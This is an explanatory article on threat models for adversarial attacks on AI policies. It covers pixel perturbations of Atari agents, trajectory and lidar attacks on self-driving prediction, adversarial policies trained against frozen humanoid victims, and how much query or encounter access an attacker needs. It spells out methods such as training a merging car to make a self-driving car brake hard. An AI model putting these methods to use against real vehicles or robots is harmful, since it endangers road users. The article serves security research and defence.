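# Gray-box access in attacks on AI policies, and when it is realistic for robots and autonomous vehicles

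## What is an adversarial policy, and what does a threat model state?

A policy is a program that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes, or to probabilities over the possible actions. The agent may be a video game character, a Go program, a warehouse robot or a car. A self-driving car observes its surroundings through cameras and other sensors such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and its actions are steering, accelerating and braking. Many driving systems use separate modules to detect objects, predict where they will go and plan a path around them. Together, the modules still turn observations into actions, so one can treat them as a single policy. Researchers who study attacks on policies ask how someone could deliberately make a policy fail, and what that person would need in order to do it.

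Engineers often train policies by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each timestep, the agent takes an action and receives a new observation and a reward, a number that measures success at the task. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), which introduced a widely used toolkit for such experiments, divides the agent's experience into episodes. Each episode starts from a random initial state and runs until the environment reaches an end state, such as a lost game or a collision. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network whose behavior depends on its weights, the numbers set during training.

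For example, an attacker might control a car that is trying to merge onto a highway in front of a self-driving car, and want to make the self-driving car brake hard for no good reason. The self-driving car's policy is the victim, and the merging car is the adversary, the agent that the attacker controls. An episode lasts from when the two cars come within sensor range until the merge is over, and a timestep is a fraction of a second. The attacker can do this in two quite different ways.

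### Changing what the victim observes

By the mid-2010s researchers knew that tiny changes to a photograph can make an image classifier mislabel it. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tested whether policies have the same weakness. They trained networks to play four Atari games (Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command) with three learning algorithms, and then altered the image on its way from the game to the network. Their method uses a cost function J that rises as the network's output moves away from the action it currently favors. The alteration is

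η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where x is the image, θ the weights, y the favored action and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel. In words: work out for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker raises the cost, and push it by ε in that direction. One such push is negligible. But the network takes in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, 28,224 numbers in all, and the pushes add up.

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 was often enough to cut the policy's score by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image records brightness in steps of about 0.004, so converting the altered frames back to that format makes them identical to the originals. This is evidence of how fragile the networks were, but it also means that nobody could deliver the attack by holding something up to a camera with 8-bit output, because rounding would remove the change. The attacker has to alter the network's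 input values directly. A cruder variant changed a few pixels by a large amount, and in Pong the most effective such change was a fake ball drawn below the real one.

Huang and colleagues also ran the attack without the victim's weights. Their attacker trained a separate policy on the same game, used it to compute the alterations, and applied them to the victim. The attack did less damage when the attacker knew less, and it did the least when the separate policy was trained with a different learning algorithm. Even then, the victim's score fell significantly in most games.

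Researchers call these observation attacks. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, counts them among the most extensively studied attacks on such policies. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites later work in which even agents built for robustness remained susceptible. Recent work still assumes much the same access. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the adversary intercepts sensor data before the policy acts on it.

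Someone attacking the self-driving car this way would have to break into the path between its camera and its network and rewrite the frames, perhaps to remove the merging car. An attacker can also change what the victim senses without breaking in, by placing a crafted object in its view. Huang and colleagues speculated that paint on a road surface might confuse a lane-following policy, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes an experiment in which black and white stickers on road signs fooled a sign classifier.

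### Acting in the world the victim shares

An adversarial policy, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) use the term in *Adversarial Policies*, is a policy trained to make a particular victim fail by acting in the same environment, without directly altering the victim's inputs. They asked whether behavior alone could make a victim fail because an attacker usually cannot change those inputs directly. Other drivers affect a self-driving car's camera image by moving their cars, but they "cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels". Similarly, a trader's orders show up in a rival program's market data, but he cannot alter anyone else's orders. In simulated contests between humanoid robots, adversarial policies beat strong victims, in some games without ever standing up.

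The argument about pixels is weaker for stickers and paint, which anyone can apply. An adversarial policy differs from both because the victim's observations are accurate and contain no planted object. For example, the victim sees a real car in the next lane, moving as a car can.

The merging car would therefore carry no device and no odd markings. It might creep toward the lane line, hang back and speed up a little, in a pattern found in training to disrupt this particular victim, until the self-driving car braked hard even though the other car never merged.

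Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, studied a similar attack on the module that predicts where nearby vehicles will go. In their example, a car drives straight but follows a slightly adjusted path. The predictor forecasts a lane change, and the self-driving car brakes to make room, which could cause a rear-end collision on a highway. They kept the adjusted path within one meter of the original, and its speeds and accelerations within the range found in the data, so that a real car could drive it. In tests on recorded traffic, the attacks raised the prediction error by around 150%, and 62.2% of them shifted the predicted path sideways or lengthwise by more than half a lane's width.

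Their attacker follows a path computed in advance for a few seconds of traffic. An adversarial policy instead chooses an action at each timestep in response to the current situation, including what the victim has just done. Gleave and colleagues credit Behzadan and Munir with an earlier study that pitted autonomous vehicles against an adversarial car.

Some authors also use "adversarial policy" for a program that has learned to add disturbances to the victim's observations. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term this way in its review of earlier work. Such a program carries out an observation attack and, like any other observation attack, needs access to the victim's inputs.

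### Goal, knowledge and capability

Whether these attacks are alarming depends on who could carry them out. Security researchers describe the attacker in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, that a claim of robustness without a threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

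The goal needs careful definition for the merging car, because a careful human driver also brakes when somebody seems about to cut in. It has to specify what counts as failure, such as an emergency stop even though the other car has stayed in its lane. Gleave and colleagues point out that even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a cooperative activity such as driving, so they studied contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Motive also matters, and Carlini and colleagues remark in a footnote that real-world adversaries may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

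Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) define the other two parts in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Knowledge is what the attacker has access to or knows about, and capability is what the attacker can alter. Three common labels describe how much of the victim the attacker can study.

- With white-box access, the attacker can read the victim's weights and internal activations (the values inside the network as it runs).
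- With gray-box access, as the term is used here, the attacker can obtain the victim's outputs again and again but cannot read its weights.
- With black-box access, the attacker starts with little or no knowledge of the victim's workings, though many authors also use the term for attackers who can query the victim freely.

None of these labels specifies what the attacker can do to the victim during the attack. When Huang and colleagues withheld the victim's weights, their attacker knew much less than before but could still rewrite every pixel. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), by contrast, the attacker only places common objects, such as pieces of cardboard, around a parked car, so that an approaching self-driving car predicts that the parked car will move into its path. Anyone could place the objects, but working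 out where to put them took white-box knowledge of the victim's perception, prediction and planning.

A reader who confuses an attacker's knowledge with their capability would misjudge both cases. The term "black-box" makes the Atari attack sound as if anyone could carry it out, and the use of cardboard makes the attack on the parked car's surroundings sound easy. Defenders also need the distinction, because keeping weights secret limits what an attacker can learn but does not stop someone from driving a car in the next lane.

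The trajectory attacks belong in the same category as the cardboard attack. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the attacker only has to drive, but finding the right path requires either all the prediction model's parameters or an interface for running the model. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) needs only a yes-or-no answer for each path it tries. On standard driving datasets, it made a vehicle's intended maneuver look different in 41% to 81% of attempts, with path changes below 0.45 meters. But the yes-or-no answer comes from comparing the model's predicted path with the true one, and a driver in the next lane can see only whether the car brakes, not the path its model predicted.

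Authors sometimes classify the same part of a threat model differently. NIST lists the ability to submit queries and receive predictions as a capability, while Carlini and colleagues treat it as a degree of knowledge. When reading any paper, it is safest to ask what the attacker could find out about the victim beforehand and what the attacker could change while the victim was running.

*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how a threat model can include unrealistic access that is easy to miss. Its attacker knows nothing of the victim's architecture, weights or gradients, and influences the victim only through its own actions, which could also describe the merging car. But the attacker also receives the victim's observations alongside its own. This is easy to arrange in a simulation, but the driver of the merging car can't see what the other car's cameras record.

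### Simulators, resets and real machines

A simulator is a program that computes how an environment responds to actions. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the maintained successor to OpenAI Gym. The library's two main commands are "step", which carries out one action and moves the simulation forward, and "reset", which puts the environment into an initial state and begins a new episode. The library can also run a batch of identical environments side by side, each with its own starting state.

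A simulator for the merging car has to let the victim react. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) contrasts replays of recorded traffic, in which the other vehicles ignore what the car does, with closed-loop simulation, in which they respond to it. Only closed-loop simulation would let an adversary learn how a victim responds to its moves. If such a simulator includes the victim's policy, the adversary can reset both cars to their starting positions after a failed merge and try something else, thousands or millions of times if necessary.

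*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) notes that a program cannot set the state of a physical environment, so restoring it takes physical action. A Waymo executive made a similar point about self-driving in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying "There is no click reboot or reload or refresh". *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) adds that each practice attempt on a robot takes machine time and human attention and causes wear.

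There is some evidence that published attacks assume more than attackers usually have. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that research is "often too generous with the attacker", for example in the number of queries it allows. They also found that every type of attack they examined was relevant to some systems in use. Their sample covered industrial AI in general, so it doesn't establish whether the same is true of robots and cars.

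An attack shown in simulation threatens a real machine only if someone can meet the attack's assumptions in the real world. Millions of people can drive, so the capability that the merging car needs is common. It is uncertain whether an attacker could also get the knowledge, which would require watching this victim respond often enough, on the road or anywhere else, to learn which movements make it fail.

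## What does an attacker with gray-box access get?

An attacker with gray-box access sees the victim's outputs but not its weights. This access has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, action sampling, the attacker meets the victim repeatedly and sees how it acts in whatever situations arise. For example, the driver of the merging car could merge in front of the same self-driving car many times. In the stronger form, network queries, the attacker can give the victim's network any input and read the output.

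Researchers have not agreed on what "gray-box" means, so a reader who sees the term in a paper's abstract can't tell what access the attacker has.

### Competing definitions

Two papers on adversarial policies share four authors but use different labels for the attacker's access. Gleave and colleagues gave their attacker "unlimited black-box access" to actions sampled from the victim's policy, but no access to its weights or activations. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action, the program picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the attacker sees only the action picked.

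Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their attacker can run KataGo's neural network on any input without reading its weights, which they call gray-box access. They use "black-box" for a harder case, in which the attacker develops an attack on one program and uses it against another that the attacker has never studied.

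*Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, divides attacks on image recognition in the same way. It classifies attacks that query the victim as gray-box because each query extracts some information from the victim, and it acknowledges that this departs from tradition. *Wild Patterns* (2017) follows the older convention, in which a black-box attacker may query the system and receive labels or confidence scores. It divides the attacker's knowledge into four components, which are the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters, and none of them covers how often the attacker may query the victim.

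*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a 2022 survey of autonomous driving by Shen, Wang and colleagues, defines a gray-box attacker as one who lacks part of the information that a white-box attack requires. In every gray-box attack it reviewed, the attacker lacked knowledge of the model's internals, such as its weights. Some attackers still needed the confidence scores that the model attaches to its outputs, and others needed detailed parameters of the car's sensors.

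In *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022) give the example of a gray-box attacker who observes the environment's states and the victim's rewards but doesn't know the details of the learning algorithm. They class an attacker who only monitors the victim's actions from outside as black-box. The driver of the merging car would be a black-box attacker in this scheme, because the driver can see the other car brake but doesn't know what reward its developers gave for braking.

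Some papers even use "gray-box" for an attacker who has the weights. *DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) presents a defense for image classifiers, and its gray-box attacker knows the undefended model but doesn't know about the added defense. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the term similarly. This usage makes sense for testing a defense, because the defense is the only thing still hidden from the attacker.

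In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a car with a large screen on its rear drives in front of the victim. The gray-box attacker has the victim's architecture and weights in advance, or a representative model that behaves similarly. Under most of the other definitions, access to the victim's weights is white-box access.

A car contains many models and other software, so *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) rates the attacker's knowledge twice, once for the model under attack and once for the whole system. An attacker who has downloaded the car's object detector but knows nothing else about the car has white-box knowledge of the model and black-box knowledge of the system. In this scheme, "gray-box" applies only to the system, for example when the attacker has the code of some components. *Dynamic Deception*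 (2026), a study of attacks by groups of pedestrians, uses the same scheme. An attacker with black-box knowledge of the model knows only its inputs and outputs, which is roughly what Wang and colleagues call gray-box access.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) criticized researchers' inconsistent use of "black box" and recommended that they state how much access they give the attacker. *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* (2023) still found "no clear dividing line" between the labels white-box, gray-box and black-box.

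### Six questions to ask instead

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* lists some questions that a paper should answer, such as whether the attacker can send test inputs and whether they see only the output class. These suit an image classifier, which handles each image separately. A policy acts over time, in a world that the attacker can also act in, so more details matter:

1. What does the attacker get back: an action, the probabilities of all the actions, or a value estimate (the network's estimate of how well the victim will do from here)?
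2. In which situations does the attacker get it: only those that arise in an encounter, or any input at all?
3. How many times?
4. Can the attacker reset a situation and repeat it?
5. Does the attacker see what the victim sees?
6. Is the victim frozen, meaning that its policy stays the same while the attacker studies it?

Here are the answers for five of the definitions. Where a definition leaves a point open but the paper's setup settles it, the answer comes from the setup. For example, the attacker in Liu and colleagues' setup knows a whole model and so can run it without limit, which settles most of the answers for their definition.

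| | Gleave and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Demontis and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Black-box | Gray-box | Gray-box | Gray-box | Gray-box |
| What comes back? | Sampled actions | Move probabilities and a win-rate estimate | Varies; confidence scores in some attacks | States and rewards, for example | Anything the undefended model computes |
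| In which situations? | Those that arise in play | Any input | Not stated | Not stated | Any input |
| How many times? | Unlimited | No limit stated | Not stated | Not stated | No limit |
| Reset and repeat? | New episodes at will, mostly from random starting positions | Yes, by entering the same position again | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Sees what the victim sees? | Partly | Yes | Not stated | Sees the state, which can differ from the victim's observation | Yes |
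| Frozen victim? | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Gleave and colleagues describe action sampling, and Wang and colleagues describe network queries. The two surveys leave most of the questions open because each had to fit dozens of attacks under three headings. As a result, two attacks with the same label in a survey can differ greatly in how hard they would be to carry out.

Some outputs give an attacker much more information than others. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls an attack "score-based" if the victim returns a confidence score for every category and "decision-based" if it returns only the category it chose. When the victim is a policy, a score-based attacker sees the probability of every action, while a decision-based attacker sees only the action taken. KataGo's network returns a probability for each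 possible next move and an estimate of its chance of winning. An attacker can compare that estimate with how the game ends to find positions that the network misjudges.

An attacker who samples actions can learn about a situation only by getting the victim into it. If the self-driving car has a weakness that appears only in heavy rain at dusk, the merging driver has to wait for a rainy evening, whereas someone who can query the network can give it such a scene as input at any time.

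An attacker who can enter any input may find failures that could never happen in a real encounter. Wang and colleagues criticize another attack on KataGo for this reason. That attack makes the program play badly by adding two stones to the board. But KataGo's network also takes the recent moves as input, and the altered record implies that KataGo itself had just chosen a seemingly poor move. An attacker who finds a weakness through queries still needs a way to trigger it in a real encounter.

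Queries also require the attacker to supply the victim's input. This is easy in Go, where both players see the whole board, but the merging driver can't see what the other car's sensors record. An attacker who only samples actions does not need the victim's input. In the experiments by Gleave and colleagues, each simulated robot could see the positions of its opponent's joints but not their speeds or the forces on them. The victim had that information about its own body, so the adversary won without seeing the victim's full input.

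The last of the six questions is whether the victim is frozen. Gleave and colleagues assume it is, arguing that developers of safety-critical systems such as autonomous vehicles normally validate a model and then freeze it, because retraining could introduce new faults. But Demontis and colleagues point out that manufacturers may update the policies in vehicles on the road from time to time. Both claims can be true if the policy stays fixed between updates, which gives the attacker until the next update to gather data. An update doesn't necessarily remove the weakness, though. Wang and colleagues found that the main weakness they had exploited in KataGo persisted even in versions trained specifically against their attack.

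### How many encounters is one probability worth?

The gap between seeing actions and seeing probabilities can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose the merging driver wants to know how often the self-driving car yields to one particular approach, with the same gap, the same speeds and the same creep toward the lane line each time. Call the true probability p. The driver repeats the approach n times and counts the fraction of encounters in which the car yields, p̂. Hoeffding's bound, a standard result about averages of independent observations, limits the chance that this fraction is off by t or more:

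P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

The driver wants an estimate within 0.05 of the truth at 95% confidence, so t is 0.05 and the right-hand side can be at most 0.05. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689 / 0.005 ≈ 737.8

The driver therefore needs 738 encounters. At ten a day, this would take more than ten weeks. If a network returns the probability of yielding, an attacker who can query it gets p exactly from a single query.

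The figure of 738 is conservative because Hoeffding's bound holds whatever the true probability is. A common approximation based on the normal distribution gives about 385 in the worst case. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of encounters, so an estimate within 0.01 would take 18,445. These figures are for one way of approaching the car. Comparing ten approaches, each to within 0.05, would take the driver 7,380 encounters.

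Probabilities are especially useful to an attacker when the failure is rare. Suppose a certain approach makes the self-driving car brake hard once in a thousand encounters. A driver who tried it 738 times would have about a 48% chance of never seeing this happen, and might reasonably give up. A query would return 0.001. The attacker could then change the approach slightly and query again to see whether the probability had risen to 0.002. They could keep improving the attack this way long before it had ever worked, while the driver on the road would have almost no evidence of which changes helped.

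The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent, that the situation is the same each time and that the car's policy does not change. The driver can't fully control any of these. Traffic, light and road surface vary, so the driver would be estimating an average over many similar situations. If the manufacturer updated the software after 400 encounters, the result would mix two policies.

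The comparison may also exaggerate the advantage of queries. Some policies always choose the same action in the same situation. If the attacker knew that the victim had such a policy, one encounter would reveal as much about its choice in that situation as a query could, although the network's scores might still show how close the decision was.

More importantly, an attacker may not need to measure any single probability accurately. Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries by reinforcement learning, which learns from single actions across a huge number of different situations. Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps without measuring how likely the victim was to take any particular action. It therefore takes 738 encounters to estimate one probability accurately, but a whole attack could take more or fewer.

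A network's output may also differ from what the victim does. KataGo normally searches ahead before it moves, so its network's probabilities only approximate how it will play. Shen and colleagues report that commercial driving systems were mostly modular, partly because this lets engineers add fixed safety rules. In such a car, a query to the prediction module returns only a predicted path. The attacker would still have to work out whether that path makes the planner brake, and whether a safety rule overrides the planner. For a single query to give the exact probability that the car yields, the car must sample its actions directly from the queried network.

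### What do studies of driving assume?

Shen and colleagues classified published attacks on autonomous driving, mainly from papers dated 2017 to 2021, by how much knowledge the attacker was assumed to have. Of the 54 attacks in their table, 36 (66.7%) were white-box, 13 (24.1%) were gray-box and 5 (9.3%) were black-box. Almost all of the gray-box and black-box attacks came from the last two years they covered, which they took as a sign that the field was becoming more realistic.

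These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They also provide little evidence about adversarial policies, since more than 86% of the surveyed work targeted perception and none targeted prediction or planning.

The more recent count by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues covers 21 papers, published up to early 2024, in which an attack on a model made the whole vehicle fail, for example by crashing or leaving its lane. Most attackers had white-box knowledge of the model, and only four papers included an attack with black-box knowledge of it. Nearly all the attacks needed only black-box knowledge of the rest of the system. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues conclude that a manufacturer should not rely on keeping the vehicle's overall design secret to protect it.

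The difference between 9.3% in the earlier survey and 19% (four of 21 papers) in the later one doesn't establish that black-box attacks have become twice as common, because the two surveys selected papers differently and used different definitions of "black-box". Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues count an attacker who can read a model's outputs but not its weights as black-box, while Shen and colleagues classify attacks that need confidence scores as gray-box.

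The labels were also hard to apply. At least two assessors read each of the 21 papers, and they initially disagreed most about how to classify the attacker's knowledge. Some papers never stated their threat model, so the assessors had to infer it from the description of the algorithm.

In *SoK*, a newer review with the same short title, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) cover 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception from 2019 to 2025. They give no totals for the three labels, but they found that black-box attacks were largely confined to cameras, while attacks on lidar and radar relied on white-box assumptions. They attribute this to camera views being easier to manipulate.

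Their own simulated attack also shows how loosely researchers use the term "gray-box". They define gray-box access as partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights. The gray-box attacker in their simulation has no access to weights or firmware, and the important knowledge it has is roughly where the car's camera and lidar sit relative to each other.

White-box access to the model therefore remains the usual assumption in this literature. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues consider white-box attacks less realistic on real roads, unless the model leaks or the attacker has a stand-in model (a surrogate) that closely resembles it.

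## How are sampled actions turned into an attack?

A driver who can only encounter a self-driving car on the road can't use its weights to calculate an attack, but can learn one by trial and error. Each encounter either makes the car brake hard or doesn't, and a reinforcement learning algorithm can use these outcomes to improve the driver's policy. This works because the victim's policy is frozen. When one player in a two-player game never changes its policy, the other can treat that player as part of the environment.

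### From two players to one

Gleave and colleagues describe the encounter as a two-player Markov game:

M = (S, (A_α, A_ν), T, (R_α, R_ν))

The subscript α stands for the adversary and ν for the victim. S is the set of possible states. For the two cars, a state would include their positions and speeds. A_α and A_ν are the sets of actions each player can take, and R_α and R_ν are their reward functions. T(s′ | s, a_α, a_ν) is the probability that the state changes from s to s′ when the players take actions a_α and a_ν. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and actions, not on earlier ones.

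Suppose that the victim is frozen and follows a policy π_ν. Its action in state s is then a random draw from fixed probabilities, written a_ν ~ π_ν(· | s), and one can average over the possible draws:

T_α(s′ | s, a_α) = Σ π_ν(a_ν | s) · T(s′ | s, a_α, a_ν)

The sum runs over all the victim's actions, so the new function T_α already accounts for the victim's behavior and depends only on the state and the adversary's own action. For example, suppose the self-driving car brakes hard with probability 0.1 when the merging car creeps toward the lane line, and a gap opens only if it brakes. For the adversary, creeping toward the line opens a gap one time in ten. The adversary can treat the victim's braking as part of the environment, because the calculation would be the same if a gust of wind opened the gap.

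The reward changes in the same way:

R′_α(s, a_α, s′) = R_α(s, a_α, a_ν, s′)

where a_ν is again the victim's sampled action. The result, M_α = (S, A_α, T_α, R′_α), is a Markov decision process, the standard one-player problem that reinforcement learning algorithms solve. The attacker looks for an adversarial policy π_α that makes the following sum as large as possible on average:

Σ γᵗ R′_α(s_t, a_α,t, s_t+1)

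Here t counts timesteps, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Gleave and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 timesteps away gets about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

Even an attacker who knew the physics of both cars perfectly could not calculate T_α, because it contains the unknown π_ν. The attacker therefore has to learn from experience, which a model-free algorithm does without first working out T_α. At each timestep, the algorithm records the state, its own action, its reward and the next state, and it gradually makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely.

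That list does not include the victim's action, so the attacker needs even less information than the term "action sampling" suggests. The merging driver needs to know only where the two cars ended up and whether the attack worked, not what command the other car's computer sent to its brakes. The attack takes many encounters because the attacker can learn about the victim only from their outcomes.

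The reduction to one player requires the victim's policy to stay fixed, and a software update to the victim changes T_α. Some victims also have memory, so their next action depends on earlier observations. That memory becomes part of the state, but the adversary can't see it. Similarly, *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) points out that fixing the opponent's policy in two-player poker leaves a one-player problem in which part of the state, the opponent's cards, is hidden. The adversary can still learn in such cases, but it has to act on incomplete information.

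### A worked example: rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a frozen victim plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a tie scores 0.

| Adversary plays | Victim plays rock (1/2) | Victim plays paper (1/4) | Victim plays scissors (1/4) | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
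| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero, meaning neither player can expect to come out ahead if both play as well as possible. But an adversary that always plays paper against this victim earns 0.25 a round on average.

A learner can discover this from its winnings alone. If it tries each move 100 times, for 300 rounds in total, and compares the average winnings, it will rank paper above rock about 99% of the time. A learner that also records the victim's moves can calculate what each of its own three moves would have earned in every round, so it reaches the same reliability in about 140 rounds. Seeing the victim's actions therefore helps but isn't necessary. It helps less directly in a contest between robots, because knowing what the victim did in one situation doesn't show how the encounter would have gone if the adversary had moved differently.

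An adversarial policy may do poorly against opponents other than its victim, because training adapts it to that victim and doesn't reward it for performing well against anyone else. Similarly, always playing paper in rock-paper-scissors is a bad strategy in general, because anyone who notices it can play scissors.

In game theory, a policy's exploitability is the amount a perfect opponent could gain against it, which is 0.25 here. It would be zero if the victim played each move a third of the time. For complicated games nobody can calculate the perfect opponent, so researchers train an adversary and see how well it does.

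*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained an adversary against a fixed copy of a program that plays Liar's Poker. It describes its result as a lower bound, because a better adversary might find better exploits. The same is true of every attack of this kind. A successful attack proves that the victim has a weakness, but an attack may fail only because the adversary was poorly trained.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used this procedure on policies for the fighting game Street Fighter. It froze each policy, trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving, and used the exploiter's success rate to measure how exploitable the policy was. Policies trained with two-player methods were mostly harder to exploit than one trained as a single player. But further tests, in which people looked for exploits, supported the conclusion that existing algorithms struggle to learn unexploitable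 strategies in such games.

### The humanoid experiments

Gleave and colleagues used this method against simulated humanoid robots, which are much more complicated victims. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In Kick and Defend, one robot takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal. In Sumo Humans, a robot wins by staying on its feet after its opponent has fallen.

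The victims were policies that other researchers had trained and released. Those researchers had trained them for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps using self-play, in which a policy practices against earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many. The adversary received a positive reward at the end of an episode if it won and a negative one if it lost or tied.

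They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used model-free algorithm. PPO alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and adjusting the policy to suit that experience. For each recorded action, it estimates the advantage Â, which is how much better things went than the algorithm expected in that state. It then maximizes the average of

min( ρ · Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â )

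where ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The function clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If an action went better than expected, Â is positive, and PPO raises the action's probability. With ε at 0.2, the value Gleave and colleagues used, it gains nothing by raising the probability above 1.2 times its old level, for example from 0.10 to more than 0.12. This prevents a few lucky episodes from changing the policy drastically.

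Small steps make learning stable but require a lot of experience. Gleave and colleagues collected 16,384 timesteps before each adjustment, so 20 million timesteps allowed about 1,220 adjustments. Because an episode of You Shall Not Pass lasts at most 500 timesteps, the adversary played its victim at least 40,000 times. In simulation, training one adversary took only about eight hours on four processor cores, with eight copies of the game running in parallel.

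The adversary won 86% of its games as the blocker in You Shall Not Pass, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It won by lying on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether an adversary wins simply because any strange behavior confuses the victim. They used one opponent that moved at random and another that didn't move at all. Both won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass, so strangeness alone wasn't enough. In Kick and Defend, they won 30% to 50% of their games, which makes an adversary's wins there less impressive.

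In a second test, Gleave and colleagues made a "masked" version of the runner, which always received the same typical starting position in place of the blocker's real one. Masking hurt the runner against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. But the masked runner beat the adversary in 99% of games. The adversary's body was just as much of an obstacle to a runner that couldn't see it, so the adversary had been winning through what the victim saw.

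The results in sumo were weaker. An adversary that falls over loses at once, so rather than lying down, it learned to kneel in the center of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best normal opponents did. Adversaries did worse still when four-legged "ants" replaced the humanoids.

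Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of the numbers the victim observes. A humanoid opponent's joint positions take up 24 of these numbers, and those of the four-legged "ant" robot take up 15. The comparison fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others, because a four-legged robot is also harder to knock off balance.

Gleave and colleagues also tried to defend the runner by continuing to train it against the adversary. This reduced the adversary's win rate to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents helped, although the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from just under half. When they repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the original adversary had, and they also beat the original runner.

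The defense did change how the adversaries won. The new ones tripped the runner with their bodies, while the first had won without contact. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that repeated retraining might protect a victim against a range of adversaries. But one round of retraining did not stop an attacker with unlimited encounters, who could simply run the training program again.

The figure of 20 million timesteps also understates how much training the attack used. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries for each victim, from different random starting points, and reported the best. This took 100 million timesteps per victim, not counting the 100 trial settings they tested while tuning the algorithm. An attacker who paid for each encounter would also pay for the failed runs.

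### Searching more widely for weaknesses

An untrained adversary learns little from a reward that arrives only at the end of an episode. In You Shall Not Pass, a randomly moving blocker almost never wins, and its losses don't show which movements were promising. The adversary may also settle on the first strategy that works and never find a better one.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, addressed this with a method they call IMAP. Their attacker doesn't know the rewards that the victim received in training. The only signal about the attack's success is whether the victim completed its task. To this they add a bonus for exploring:

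J_IMAP = J_AP + τ · J_I

J_AP is higher the less often the victim succeeds, J_I is the exploration bonus and τ sets how much the bonus counts. They tested four bonuses, which reward the adversary for:

- reaching as many different states as possible
- reaching states that its earlier versions rarely reached
- drawing the victim toward a chosen bad state, such as the position where it started
- behaving differently from its own earlier versions

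An adversary could keep collecting these bonuses without ever attacking. Zheng and colleagues therefore lower τ whenever the adversary's results get worse, which shifts its effort from exploring to winning.

The experiments on two-player games used the second bonus, applied to the states of both players. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 83.91% of games, compared with 59.64% in a rerun of Gleave and colleagues' method. In Kick and Defend, its win rate rose from 47.02% to 56.96%. Setting the weight on the victim's half of the bonus to zero reduced the win rate in You Shall Not Pass to about 60%, so the benefit apparently came much more from pushing the victim into unfamiliar situations than from variety in the adversary's own movements.

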